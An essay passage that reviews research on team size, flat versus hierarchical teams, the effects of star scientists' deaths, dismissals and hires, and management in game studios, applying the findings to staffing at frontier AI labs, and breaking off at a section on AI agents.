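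Two teams of ten can divide their work very differently, so some studies look at structure as well as size. Many journals now require authors to state what each of them did. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) analysed 89,575 of these statements from four journals and sorted the tasks into leading and supporting. Leading tasks include conceiving, designing, supervising, coordinating and writing, while supporting tasks include collecting data, running experiments and commenting on drafts.

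The lead ratio is the share of a paper's authors who have a leading task. If four of ten authors lead, the ratio is 0.4, which is about average. Teams with a high ratio are called "flat", and those with a low ratio are called "tall". Flat teams combined topics in more unusual ways, and their papers scored as more disruptive. Tall teams' papers got more citations in the first ten years, but flat teams' papers got more after twenty. Leaders published more in tall teams, while supporters published more in flat ones. The same person's work was also more disruptive in a flat team than in a tall team of the same size.

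Zuckerberg used "flat" to mean few layers of management, so this finding doesn't necessarily support his plan for a flat lab. Xu and colleagues count supervising and coordinating as forms of leadership, so a team with several managers could be flat by their definition. A team could also be tall without any managers if one person had all the ideas.

Xu and colleagues extended the results to 16.4 million papers, most of which have no contribution statements, by training a model to predict who led from information such as each author's career length, citations and number of earlier papers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ratios, so they explained less than half of the variation. A more serious problem is that the model may partly identify a team as flat because it has many accomplished members. The apparent benefits of flatness could then be benefits of talent density.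 Xu and colleagues adjust for team size and differences in career age, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, and they say the causality is unclear.

*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which measures power by career age, also finds that flat teams have more impact. It cites earlier research suggesting that flat structures suit changing and ambiguous tasks, while hierarchies can help when work is stable and predictable. A lab does both kinds of work, from searching for a new architecture to running a cluster day to day.

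Larger teams also divide their work more. Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann found this in *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020) by comparing the tasks that authors reported in 12,964 articles. Many teams also appeared to break common rules that require every author to take part in both the thinking and the practical work. Universities therefore seem to divide research much as labs do once a project gets big enough. These contribution statements show only how teams divided the work, not whether they would have done better with generalists. Authors also write them after the project is over, when they may care more about sharing credit than about keeping an exact record.

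### Academic and industry teams in AI

The most useful data on AI research teams come from conference papers, which the 2019 study of team size left out. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared university, company and joint teams using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020.

Papers by joint industry-academic teams had the most citations. Part of this advantage came from the teams' larger size and more established members, but some remained after Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, seniority, year and field. Their estimates imply that a joint paper got roughly 15% more citations than a comparable industry paper and almost 40% more than an academic one. Academic papers were the most novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, and industry papers were the least. Larger teams' papers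 were more cited and more novel, so this study doesn't support the idea that small teams are more original in AI.

Companies built many more leading models than universities did. In a set of 173 notable language and vision models, 25 of those from 2022 came from industry teams and two from academic teams. This gap probably reflects companies' greater computing power and data more than the quality of their researchers, many of whom had trained in academia.

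Joint papers by industry and university researchers differed in novelty and citations depending on who led them. In AI papers, the first and last authors usually direct the work. When both came from industry, joint papers resembled industry papers, with many citations and less novelty, while those led by university researchers were more novel but less cited. If the same is true of star researchers and engineers, hiring both may matter less than deciding who directs the project. But industry researchers may lead the projects that need the most compute, in which case the differences come from the type of project rather than from who leads it.

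Universities and companies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to test elite teams against mixed ones. A company team may consist entirely of stars, and a university team may be one professor with five students. The main limitation is the measure of success. A paper can combine unusual sources without containing a good idea, and researchers may cite a company's paper mainly because they use its model.

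### What papers miss about a frontier lab

A frontier lab puts most of its effort into one integrated model. Citations to a five-person paper provide some information about those five people's work. But hundreds of people contribute to a model, and readers can't tell from its test scores which of their changes helped. A citation database would count GPT-4's roughly 280 contributors as one team, although they worked in many smaller ones.

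Labs also keep much of their best work secret, because a published method helps rivals. The papers they release are therefore a skewed sample of what their teams achieve. An engineer who makes training 5% cheaper may be worth millions of dollars to the lab but never appear in a publication record, while someone who publishes a widely cited method that the lab never uses looks far more productive.

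Author lists can also make a team look smaller than it is. According to *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), small groups of visiting researchers do most of the research at the world's largest scientific facilities. Those groups still depend on the people who build and run the machines, whether or not those people are listed as authors. OpenAI's smallest project teams depend on the rest of the company in a similar way.

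A lab may not want disruption, either. On the disruption index, most of the engineering and data improvements that Amodei credits for Anthropic's advantages would count as developing earlier work. So even if Wu and colleagues are right about team size, a lab could reasonably want large teams for most of its work and a few small ones to look for new methods. Small teams' papers also often take a decade or more to show their influence, while a lab may release several models in a year.

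Labs could study the question much better with their own records. They know who proposed each experiment, who ran it, how much compute it used and whether the change ended up in the final model. With a few years of this data, a lab could follow the same researcher through different teams, as Ahmadpoor and Jones did, and measure how much the model improved instead of counting citations.

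## What happens to colleagues when star scientists die, leave or arrive

Natural experiments avoid much of the selection bias that makes publication records hard to interpret. Economists have studied sudden deaths, the Nazi dismissals of 1933 and the collapse of the Soviet Union, comparing people affected by each event with similar people who weren't.

### Sudden deaths in the life sciences

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the field. These scientists had won major funding or prizes, or had exceptional records of citations or patents. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They left 5,267 coauthors who taught at American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these coauthors with coauthors of living stars, choosing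 matches with similar careers, output and histories of collaboration.

After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Their output excluding papers written with the star still fell by about 5%. The loss took three or four years to become clear and didn't go away.

One might expect this if the deaths broke up working teams, but most of the collaborations had already ended. On average, the last joint paper was nine years old. Recent and frequent coauthors did not lose significantly more than the others. The estimates imply the following falls in output for different groups:

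| Coauthors | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| Worked on topics closest to the star's (top quarter) | 17% |
| Worked on less similar topics | 6% |
| Star was among the most cited quarter of the elite | 11% |
| Star was less cited | 3% |
| Worked at the star's institution | 5% |
| Worked elsewhere | 9% |
| Shared only papers on which both were in the middle of the author list | None |
| Had a closer connection than that | 9% |

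Only the difference between topics is statistically significant, and it barely meets the usual 5% threshold. Still, the pattern suggests that coauthors lost a source of ideas. Losing a star with connections to grant committees was no worse for coauthors than losing another star, so access to money probably doesn't explain the result.

An 8% loss per coauthor is large in total because each star had about 47 of these coauthors. Even a 5% loss for each adds up to the output of about two and a half coauthors. The average star had published about 140 papers and the average coauthor 88, so the star's own output equalled that of only about 1.6 coauthors. By this rough estimate, which ignores the quality of the papers, a star's effect on other people's output could be larger than the star's own output.

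Most of these coauthors were established scientists, often with grants and laboratories of their own. At a frontier lab, people work on the same model every day, so losing a star might hurt them more. But the company keeps the chips and the star's code and experimental results. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in fields that rely more on expensive equipment.

### When outsiders move in

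A star's death can also make room for other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons‐Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with those of similar scientists who lived. The dead stars' collaborators published less in these subfields, as the earlier study would suggest. But scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the subfield.

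Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. A star who makes collaborators more productive can therefore still hold back the field by discouraging people with different ideas.

This could be worse inside a company. A biologist who disagrees with a star can apply for a separate grant, but a researcher at a frontier lab has to get chips from managers who listen to the star. A lab could reduce the problem by reserving some compute for projects its leading researchers don't believe in. Losing the star would be a poor solution, since the outsiders who benefit may work for the lab's rivals.

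### Some stars help their colleagues more than others

In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) objects that the usual definition of a star considers only a person's own output. Oettl quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2011 remark that an exceptional person is 100 times better than someone who is pretty good, and a Google executive's claim that a top engineer is worth at least 300 average ones. Oettl also measured helpfulness, by counting how often authors in *The Journal of Immunology* thanked someone in their acknowledgements.

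Oettl called immunologists highly productive if they had ever been in the top 5% for both citations and publications, and highly helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% for acknowledgements. Three acknowledgements were enough to reach the top 20% in 1995. Oettl then compared the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died with the coauthors of similar living immunologists.

| Type | Own output | Helpfulness | Number who died | Change in coauthors' output, relative to the death of a nonstar |
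|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | High | High | 35 | 16% lower |
| Maven | Average | High | 28 | 14% lower |
| Lone wolf | High | Average | 17 | No clear difference |
| Nonstar | Average | Average | 69 | (Baseline) |

Output again gives more weight to papers in highly cited journals and excludes papers written with the person who died. The number of papers fell no more than after a nonstar's death, so the loss seems to have been in the quality of the coauthors' papers. Mavens' deaths did more harm to their coauthors than lone wolves' deaths did, even though mavens had published fewer than half as many papers, so a lab that looked only at individual results would have hired the lone wolves.

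The finding about lone wolves is the weakest because there were only 17 of them. Oettl also calculates the margins of error as if each pair of scientist and coauthor were separate evidence, although all of one scientist's coauthors experience the same death, so the true uncertainty is larger than they show. Some of the deaths may also have been expected, which would have given coauthors time to find help elsewhere.

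The kind of help also mattered. Losing someone whom authors thanked for advice or criticism lowered output by about 15%. The estimated drop was 14% for help with tests and tools, though this estimate was less precise. It was 10% for materials such as cells and antibodies, and a statistically insignificant 4% for technical assistance. Oettl suggests that technical assistance is easier to replace. However, everyone in the sample was a publishing immunologist, so the study provides little evidence about full-time technicians.

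People with good research taste can advise on experiments, while help with tests and tools resembles the work of evaluation and infrastructure staff at a frontier lab. Both kinds of help seem to benefit people well beyond a single project.

### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed "non-Aryans" and political opponents from the civil service, including universities. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to lose a post. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012) reports that universities dismissed between 13% and 18% of their researchers within two years, including several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half their scientists while others lost none, even within the same university.

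Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used these differences to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs. Waldinger found no sign that those who lost colleagues fell behind those who lost nobody, even when the lost colleagues were of very high quality or had shared their specialty, such as theoretical physics. If a good department makes its members more productive, losing excellent colleagues should have set them back.

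The working paper *Peer effects in science* (2009) estimates that losing a coauthor of average quality, by contrast, lowered a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. These losses are larger than the 8% that American life scientists suffered, possibly because the dismissed scientists usually emigrated and almost entirely stopped working with people in Germany, which ended active collaborations.

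小野塚 points out that colleagues often hadn't known who had a Jewish grandparent, so most of the dismissed scientists had probably been ordinary members of their departments until 1933. This makes it less likely that Waldinger found no effect because colleagues had already been avoiding them. But the dismissals also left posts and laboratories empty, and these may have made up for what the remaining scientists lost by no longer talking with their dismissed colleagues.

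Doctoral students suffered much more than professors. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied mathematics students whose departments had lost professors. Raising the quality of a department's faculty by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a good and an average department, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish a dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Waldinger's explanation in *Peer Effects in Science* is that students have no professional network outside their university, while professors can rely on coauthors elsewhere.

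New researchers at a frontier lab are in a similar position to the students, and secrecy makes it hard for even experienced staff to get outside help. Stars may therefore matter more to their colleagues in a lab than they did to German professors. But judging by the MATS interviews, senior researchers have little time to teach, and a star who never supervises anyone may do little for newcomers.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

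Allied bombing in the Second World War destroyed many university buildings, and some departments lost far more than others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used this to compare the loss of people with the loss of physical capital:

| Loss | Immediate fall in a department's output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
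| 10% of physical capital | 0.05 standard deviations | The department recovered |

Losing people did four times as much immediate damage to a department's output as losing the same share of its buildings. This is consistent with Waldinger's finding about colleagues, because the department also lost the work that the departed scientists would have done themselves. The damage was much greater when those scientists were stars, and Waldinger concludes that this was because stars attract other successful scientists. Departments that lost stars hired weaker people for years.

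Evidence from universities bombed in the 1940s doesn't show that a frontier lab should care more about researchers than about compute, because a chemistry building of that time is very different from a cluster of chips. Mathematicians could work at home after an air raid, and physicists needed far less equipment than they do now, but labs can't train a language model without chips. Estimates of how easily labs can replace compute with staff range from quite easily to not at all, and the bombing evidence can't narrow that range.

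The difference in how long the losses lasted is more relevant. A lab can buy a new building or new chips, though it may have to wait for the chips. Replacing a researcher who attracted other good researchers may take much longer, because the people who would have come have gone elsewhere. OpenAI had others ready to promote when it lost several leaders in 2024, but a lab whose reputation depended on one or two people would have had more trouble.

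### What a star hire does for a department

Studies of deaths and dismissals measure the effect of losing a star, but a lab usually wants to know what it would gain by hiring one. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) tracks evolutionary biology departments before and after a star arrived and compares them with departments that hadn't hired one. It separates the work of incumbents, who were already there, from that of people who joined later.

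The working-paper version, *Why Stars Matter*, reports that incumbents as a whole became no more productive after a star arrived. Those who worked on topics related to the star's did better, but the rest did worse, and the two effects cancelled out. The department benefited mainly by recruiting better people afterwards. This effect was strongest at mid-ranked institutions, perhaps because the best departments could already attract whomever they wanted.

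Suppose a department of 20 people replaces two of them each year, and a star's presence lets it hire people who are 20% more productive than those it would otherwise have hired. After five years, half the department would be new hires and total output would be 10% higher, even though no incumbent had improved. A frontier lab may see the benefit sooner because it grows faster. Anthropic roughly tripled its staff in 2024, so most of the people working there at the end of the year had joined during it.

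Evidence from star hires is less secure than evidence from deaths because departments hire stars deliberately. A department that has just received a large donation may hire a star and several other good people, which would make the donation's effects look like the star's. Comparison departments help only if they were improving at the same rate. Meta's recruitment after 2025 is even harder to interpret, because Meta kept attracting well-known researchers after hiring the first ones but also offered exceptional pay and compute.

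The star's own work may also be worse after the move, as the experience of star financial analysts who change firms suggests. And much of the recruitment benefit is a loss to other employers, because the same recruits would have been productive there too. AI research as a whole therefore gains much less than the company does, though that needn't bother a company in a race.

### When newcomers crowd people out

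Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation from the West for decades and were strong in different specialties from the Americans. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, about a third to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians whose specialties were strong in the Soviet Union with those whose specialties were weak there.

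The Americans who faced the most competition published less after 1992 and were less likely to produce an outstanding paper. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total.

Universities had not created many more jobs for mathematicians, and journals had not added many more pages, so the newcomers took places that Americans would otherwise have had. Limited compute could have the same effect in a lab. If a company hires ten excellent researchers without buying more chips, their experiments will replace some of their colleagues'. The lab still gains if the new experiments are better, but it gains less than the new researchers produce, because their colleagues produce less.

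### Collaborators, neighbours and competitors

The life scientists had all written papers with the star who died, while most of the American mathematicians had never worked with the Soviets who arrived. This may explain why the life scientists who worked on the same topics as the star lost most from the death, whereas the mathematicians lost when talented people joined their specialty.

A second study of the same emigration, Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), supports this explanation. The mathematicians who stayed behind benefited from having fewer competitors in their specialty but suffered from losing a high-quality coauthor. Similarly, the physicists and chemists Waldinger studied suffered from losing coauthors but not from losing other colleagues in their department.

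The department studies are harder to reconcile. Agrawal and colleagues found that a star's arrival helped incumbents in related areas, while Waldinger found no effect from losing colleagues in the same specialty. A department that hires a star may also invest in that specialty, or modern biologists may be more likely to start collaborating with a new colleague than German professors were in the 1930s, but nobody has tested which explanation is right.

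In a frontier lab, the same person can be a collaborator, a neighbour and a competitor for compute. Suppose 100 equally good researchers share a lab's compute, and a new star takes 10% of it. If each researcher's output is proportional to their compute, the 100 together lose the output of ten researchers, so the star has to do the work of ten to make up for it. If the star's advice also makes each of the 100 about 5% more productive, the star has to do the work of only five or six.

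The 5% figure comes from life scientists, and no star could work closely with 100 people, so the benefit might be smaller. The benefit also depends on how the lab organises its work. Researchers on OpenAI's smallest exploratory projects, for example, may do little more than work near each other and compete for the same chips. A lab that wants its stars to improve other people's work has to give them reasons and time, for example by having them review experiments outside their own projects or supervise new staff.

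## What studies of firms and teams show about stars, managers and support staff

Most of the scientists in the studies of deaths and dismissals ran their own projects. A frontier lab has to combine the work of hundreds of people into one model, and its managers decide who works with whom. Investment banks, sports teams and game studios are closer to a frontier lab in some respects, and researchers can compare the number of stars on each team with its performance.

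### Can a team have too many stars?

*Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein, 2011) tested whether groups with more star stock analysts were more effective. The first stars helped, later ones helped less, and eventually adding another made the group less effective. Stock analysts study companies for investment banks and advise clients on shares. The paper counted analysts as stars if they made *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of the best, which is based on an annual poll of money managers. Fewer than 5% of American analysts made the list in 1996.

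strategy+business' *The Diminishing Returns of All-star Teams* gives the turning points. Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein used the rankings from 1996 to 2001 and a survey in which 3,000 clients rated banks' research departments. At banks with highly regarded analysts, such as Morgan Stanley, ratings fell once stars made up more than 44.6% of the group. At less prestigious banks they didn't fall until the share reached 70%. These figures sound more precise than they can be, since a turning point at 70% is only as reliable as the number of groups above it.

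The usual explanation is that stars compete with one another for status and stop sharing information. How much this matters depends on how interdependent their tasks are. In a hypothetical group of ten, each star produces 3 units of work and everyone else produces 1. Ten stars working separately would produce 30 units. But if the members rely on one another's help, and rivalry between each pair of stars reduces the group's output by 0.4 units, ten stars would produce only 12 units because they form 45 pairs. A group of five stars and five others has only 10 such pairs, so it would produce 16 units.

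Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein adjusted for individual performance, so their result is mainly about status. A group could apparently have too many famous people without having too many able ones. This fits DeepSeek's policy of hiring for ability rather than reputation, although some of its researchers have since become famous.

Status competition also appeared in an experiment with executives. Government Executive's *Powerful People are Terrible at Making Decisions Together* (2016) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, divided healthcare executives on a leadership retreat into groups. Each group had to decide which of several fictional job candidates to recommend to its chief executive, and independent reviewers assessed recordings of the discussions. Groups with more high-ranking executives found the task harder and competed more for status. AI labs face a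 similar task when they decide which researcher's idea goes into the next model, but the experiment looked at executives' rank, which is different from research ability.

### The dispute over sports teams

Sport offers better measures of individual ability. Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) compared three sports in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*. They expected too much talent to hurt teams in football and basketball, where players depend on one another constantly, but not in baseball, where a batter faces the pitcher alone.

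| | Football | Basketball | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | National teams in qualifying periods for two World Cups | NBA, ten seasons | Major League Baseball, ten seasons |
| Observations | 415 | 297 | 300 |
| Who counts as top talent | Players at the world's richest clubs | Top third by estimated wins added | Top third by wins above replacement |
| Average share of top talent | 7% | 34% | 34% |
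| Share at which the fitted curve peaks | 60% | 51% | 78% |

The peaks come from the curves that Swaab and colleagues fitted without adjusting for other factors. They concluded that talent eventually hurt football and basketball teams but never baseball teams. The baseball curve also peaks, but at a share of talent far above what almost any team has.

Swaab and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve, which adds a multiple of the squared talent share to a straight line. If the benefit of talent shrinks as a team gets more of it, such a curve has to turn downwards somewhere, even if adding talent never makes a real team worse. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn pointed out this weakness in the method on their blog, Data Colada, within months of the paper's publication.

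In *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that very few national football teams can have had a high share of elite players, since the average was 7% with a standard deviation of 16%. The fitted curve for team performance rises all the way from 0% to 50%. Swaab and colleagues replied that the strongest version of their argument "may not be as robust as we initially thought". They added that diminishing returns still matter to an employer because stars cost more than average players.

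Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021), in *Never Too Much*, reanalysed the basketball data. Only 27 of the 297 observations lay beyond the curve's peak. They replaced the curve with two straight lines, one for teams with less talent and one for teams with more. If too much talent does harm, the first line should rise and the second should fall, but the second was flat. They then collected 1,417 observations from 64 seasons and found that more talent still helped the most talented teams, though by less than it helped the others.

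In *Never Too Much*, Long, Graf and Bilalić (2024) found a similar result in football, using data on 780 team-seasons from seven European leagues. The share of talented players on a team had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.88 with the share of points it won, depending on how strictly they defined talent. They found diminishing returns only when they counted the top 20% of players or fewer as talented, and they never found that teams with more talent did worse.

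However, Long and colleagues used ratings of players' performance in the same matches that decided the team's results. If five stars refuse to pass to one another, their ratings will probably drop, and some of them will no longer count as stars. A talented team that lost because it failed to cooperate would then appear in the data as a team with little talent. The basketball statistics have the same problem. The original football study avoided it because players had earned their club contracts elsewhere, but it had too few teams with many elite players.

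Swaab and colleagues also tried to show that poor coordination was the cause. Their measure of coordination in basketball combined assists (passes that lead directly to a score), shooting accuracy and defensive rebounds. Teams with the most talent did no better on it than teams with somewhat less, and this seemed to explain part of the decline in wins. But accurate shooting helps a team win whether or not it results from good coordination, so the measure is partly a measure of success. Gula and colleagues found no reliable decline in coordination either.

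The evidence that adding stars brings diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm. A lab need not turn down a star for fear of having too many, but $30 million may be too much to pay for one. A basketball team also has a fixed number of places, so a star takes the place of a weaker player, whereas a lab can hire both if it has enough money and compute.

### What happens when a star changes employer

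A lab that hires stars from rivals needs them to perform as well as they did in their old jobs. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts suit such a study because little else about their work changes when they switch employers. Most stayed in the New York area, covered the same industry and served the same clients.

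Groysberg and colleagues found that 46% of star analysts on Wall Street did poorly in the year after they changed employers. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. Yet 85% of the people they interviewed thought that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

The size of the drop depended on where the stars went and who came with them. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them* that performance fell most among stars who moved to firms with fewer capabilities and those who moved alone. Stars who moved between similar firms did worse for two years. Those who moved to better firms, or brought colleagues, showed no significant decline.

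One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour. Part of what looked like the star's ability had been the assistant's work. By contrast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that hair stylists and chefs can take their skills and customers with them.

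The 20% figure may overstate the loss. A bank is most likely to hire analysts who have just had an unusually good year, and their next year would probably have been worse anyway. Clients also vote partly on how accessible and responsive an analyst is, so someone with fewer assistants can fall in the rankings while giving equally good advice. Stars who persuade a whole team to follow them may also differ from those who move alone. But none of this easily explains why the drop was largest among those who moved to weaker firms.

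Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI, so they kept a working team but lost access to OpenAI's computers. Meta recruited from several labs but could offer researchers enormous amounts of compute. Each company therefore had one of the two advantages that protected star analysts. A researcher who joins a small start-up alone has neither, and may have to build tools that colleagues at the old lab maintained.

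About 36% of the stars that banks hired left within three years, and another 29% left in the following two. By that standard, Andrew Tulloch's departure from Meta after 11 months was early but not extraordinary.

New stars can also take resources from their colleagues. *Starstruck* (Prato and Ferraro, 2018) uses data from 1996 to 2007 to compare the profitability of analysts' recommendations before and after their firm hired a star. IESE, Ferraro's business school, reports that the existing analysts did no better on balance, and that those with lower status may do worse because they lose resources. One would expect the same in a lab if a new star received chips that others had been using. But the know-how a star brings could be worth more in a lab than in a bank, because colleagues working on the same model can all use it.

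### Producers and designers in computer games

Unlike these studies, *People and Process, Suits and Innovators* (Mollick, 2012) compares stars with managers. It uses data on 854 computer games that earned more than $4 billion in total. They were commercial PC games from 1994 to 2006, according to *Who has a greater impact on a game's financial performance* (OToole, 2012). Published credits name the people who made each game, so Mollick could follow individuals from one team to another.

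Mollick focused on two jobs. The designer invents the game and guides the team in making it. The producer, whose job is closer to a software project manager's than a film producer's, manages the team and is responsible for finishing on time and within budget. The average team had 56 people, often joined by several dozen temporary workers. A core team of 35 people spent 18 months making one 2004 game, which contained 480,000 lines of code.

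Producers accounted for more of the differences in revenue than designers did. Klement, in *In praise of the (good) middle manager*, puts the producers' share at about 22% and the designers' at about 8%. There was good reason to expect the opposite, because creative ability seems to vary enormously, while managers such as producers have to work within their company's rules. Mollick cites older studies in which a top programmer did as much work as 10 to 20 average ones.

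Mollick could estimate these shares because people work in different combinations. Suppose a producer makes four successful games at two companies, each with a different designer, and those designers do less well with other producers. The model then attributes part of the success to the producer. If all four games came from one company whose other games also sold well, the model would attribute more of the success to the company. It does this for everyone at once and allows for games with several producers or designers. It then estimates how much revenue varies between producers, between designers and between companies.

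Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 22% share of the variance means that a producer who is one standard deviation better than average raises a game's revenue by √0.22, or 0.47, of the standard deviation across all games. For a designer, the increase is √0.08, or 0.28. By this measure, producers matter about 1.7 times as much as designers, although their share of the variance is almost three times as large. Klement's claim that replacing a poor manager with a good one can raise revenue by a quarter doesn't follow from the variance shares.

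A job can also be essential yet explain only a small share of the variation in revenue. If every designer were equally brilliant, designers would explain none of the variation, even though no game could succeed without one. In the companies Mollick studied, producers differed more than designers in their effect on revenue. One possible reason is that the companies chose designers more skillfully or more carefully than they chose producers. If so, a company could gain more by improving how it selects managers than by looking for even better designers.

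Companies don't assign producers to games at random. They may give their most trusted producers the biggest budgets or the sequel to a popular game, and the model would then attribute the resulting sales to the producer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why middle managers may be the most important people in your company* reports Mollick's own explanation that managers matter through how they run projects. Allocating resources is part of that job, so a good producer's game may earn more partly because the producer secured more money for it, which may leave less for the company's other games.

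### Technicians, postdocs and ordinary scientists

Brooks proposed a surgical team, in which several assistants support a star programmer, but he did not present it as a finding. The idea can be tested in biology laboratories, where a professor usually leads students, postdocs and technicians. In *Bringing the Lab Back In*, Conti and Liu (2015) studied the laboratories of MIT's biology department from 1966 to 2000. Larger laboratories published more, but breakthrough papers were associated specifically with technicians and with postdocs who had won their own fellowships.

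Fellowship holders have already passed a competition, so their contribution supports selective hiring. The result for technicians is more surprising, because they seldom get credit for ideas. Barley and Bechky (1994), who observed technicians in biology laboratories for *In the Backrooms of Science*, suggest an explanation. The technicians spent much of their time finding out why a procedure had failed, and they knew things about the materials and instruments that the scientists often didn't. An AI lab's infrastructure engineers have similar knowledge of its clusters.

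It is hard to tell from the MIT data whether the staff led to the breakthroughs. A professor with a promising idea can raise more money, hire more technicians and attract better postdocs, so the idea may explain both the staff and the breakthrough. Oettl's study of immunologists' deaths is less prone to this problem, but it can't establish how much full-time technicians matter.

*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that some of what looks like individual brilliance is other people's work. The study analysed the publications of nearly 79,000 American professors and found that those at prestigious universities published more mainly because they had larger groups of funded students and postdocs. The advantage was largely absent in fields where professors don't usually write papers with their groups.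 A frontier lab that judges candidates by their publication records may therefore credit them with work done by their old research groups.

Drug companies are closer to frontier labs in size and purpose. *Building Dynamic Capabilities* (Rothaermel and Hess, 2007) followed 81 of them from 1980 to 2001 and measured their innovation by their biotechnology patents. It defined stars as scientists whose publications and citations were both at least three standard deviations above the average. Companies with more stars got more patents, but this link disappeared once the study accounted for the companies' other scientists.

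Ordinary scientists may have done the inventing, and earlier studies may have credited stars with their work. But those scientists may have joined because of a star. Agrawal and colleagues found that university departments benefited from a star mainly through later recruitment. If the same was true of drug companies, adjusting for the number of ordinary scientists would hide much of what the stars contributed. Counting patents also gives a minor invention as much weight as a major drug, which probably favours companies with many competent scientists over those with a few exceptional ones.

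### How much does a group's ablest member matter?

Psychologists can control who works together far better than anyone can in a company, but only on short tasks. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained over 40% of the differences in performance.

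This factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the group's most intelligent member. Even the higher correlation explains less than 4% of the variation. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the conversation more evenly.

Later studies reached different conclusions. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported three studies of 312 people in which individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups and turn-taking made no difference. *The structure of group task performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reexamined earlier data and argued that the evidence for a single factor behind group performance was weak. Participants who made little effort on any of the tasks could have produced part of the pattern.

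*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) answered these criticisms with a much larger analysis, combining 22 studies that covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how well a group worked together predicted that factor better than the members' skill did. Its size makes it the best evidence on the question, but it can't fully explain why Bates and Gupta got such a different answer, and two of its five authors, including Woolley, had also worked on the original study.

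Even if Riedl and colleagues are right, their finding may not apply to research. Their participants needed no special training, so most could contribute to every task. If only one person in a group of five knows why large training runs become unstable, having that person in the group matters even more than whether the other four listen, though that matters a great deal too. The studies are more relevant to meetings where everyone understands the results and the group has to decide what to do next.

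### Which of these settings is most like a frontier lab?

Stock analysts resemble a lab's researchers in pay and in how often rivals poach them, but they write separate reports, so one bad report doesn't spoil the rest. Their work is more like a lab's small exploratory projects than its main training run. Drug companies are a better comparison for a lab's search for new methods, because both test many candidates, expect most to fail and can earn back the cost from one success.

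Basketball teams have to produce a result together, like the people who decide on a model's final design. But all the players do roughly the same work, and the league's statistics leave out the coaches, doctors and analysts who support them. So even a perfect study of star players couldn't show whether a team should spend its next million on a player or on better training facilities.

A game studio is the closest comparison to a lab that has to deliver one model. Its programmers, artists and designers have to fit their work together in one piece of software, and a fault in one part can ruin the rest. Somebody also has to decide which good ideas to leave out so that the team can finish. Mollick's result is therefore the most relevant evidence here that a lab should choose its managers as carefully as its researchers.

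But game studios don't need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and they mostly use established methods. A game can also fail because players dislike it, even if the team did excellent technical work. Mollick compared designers with producers, and those jobs don't match a lab's exactly. A programme manager's work is much like a producer's, but a technical lead such as Sebastian Borgeaud decides what goes into the model, as a designer does for a game, and also has to keep the whole project within its limits, as a producer does. If the best technical leads are star researchers who can also manage, a lab can't use Mollick's figures to decide which of the two skills to pay for.

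## What AI agents change about who is needed

The banks, sports teams and game studios in those studies had to fill every job with a person. Frontier labs no longer do, because AI agents (programs built on language models that can write code, run it and react to the results) now do much of the work in execution roles. This seems to favour a small elite team, since a lab may need far fewer engineers if agents can build whatever a star researcher thinks of. In Garicano's hierarchy, the star would still be the expert, but the staff would be software, which the lab could expand in minutes.

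### Eight times as much code

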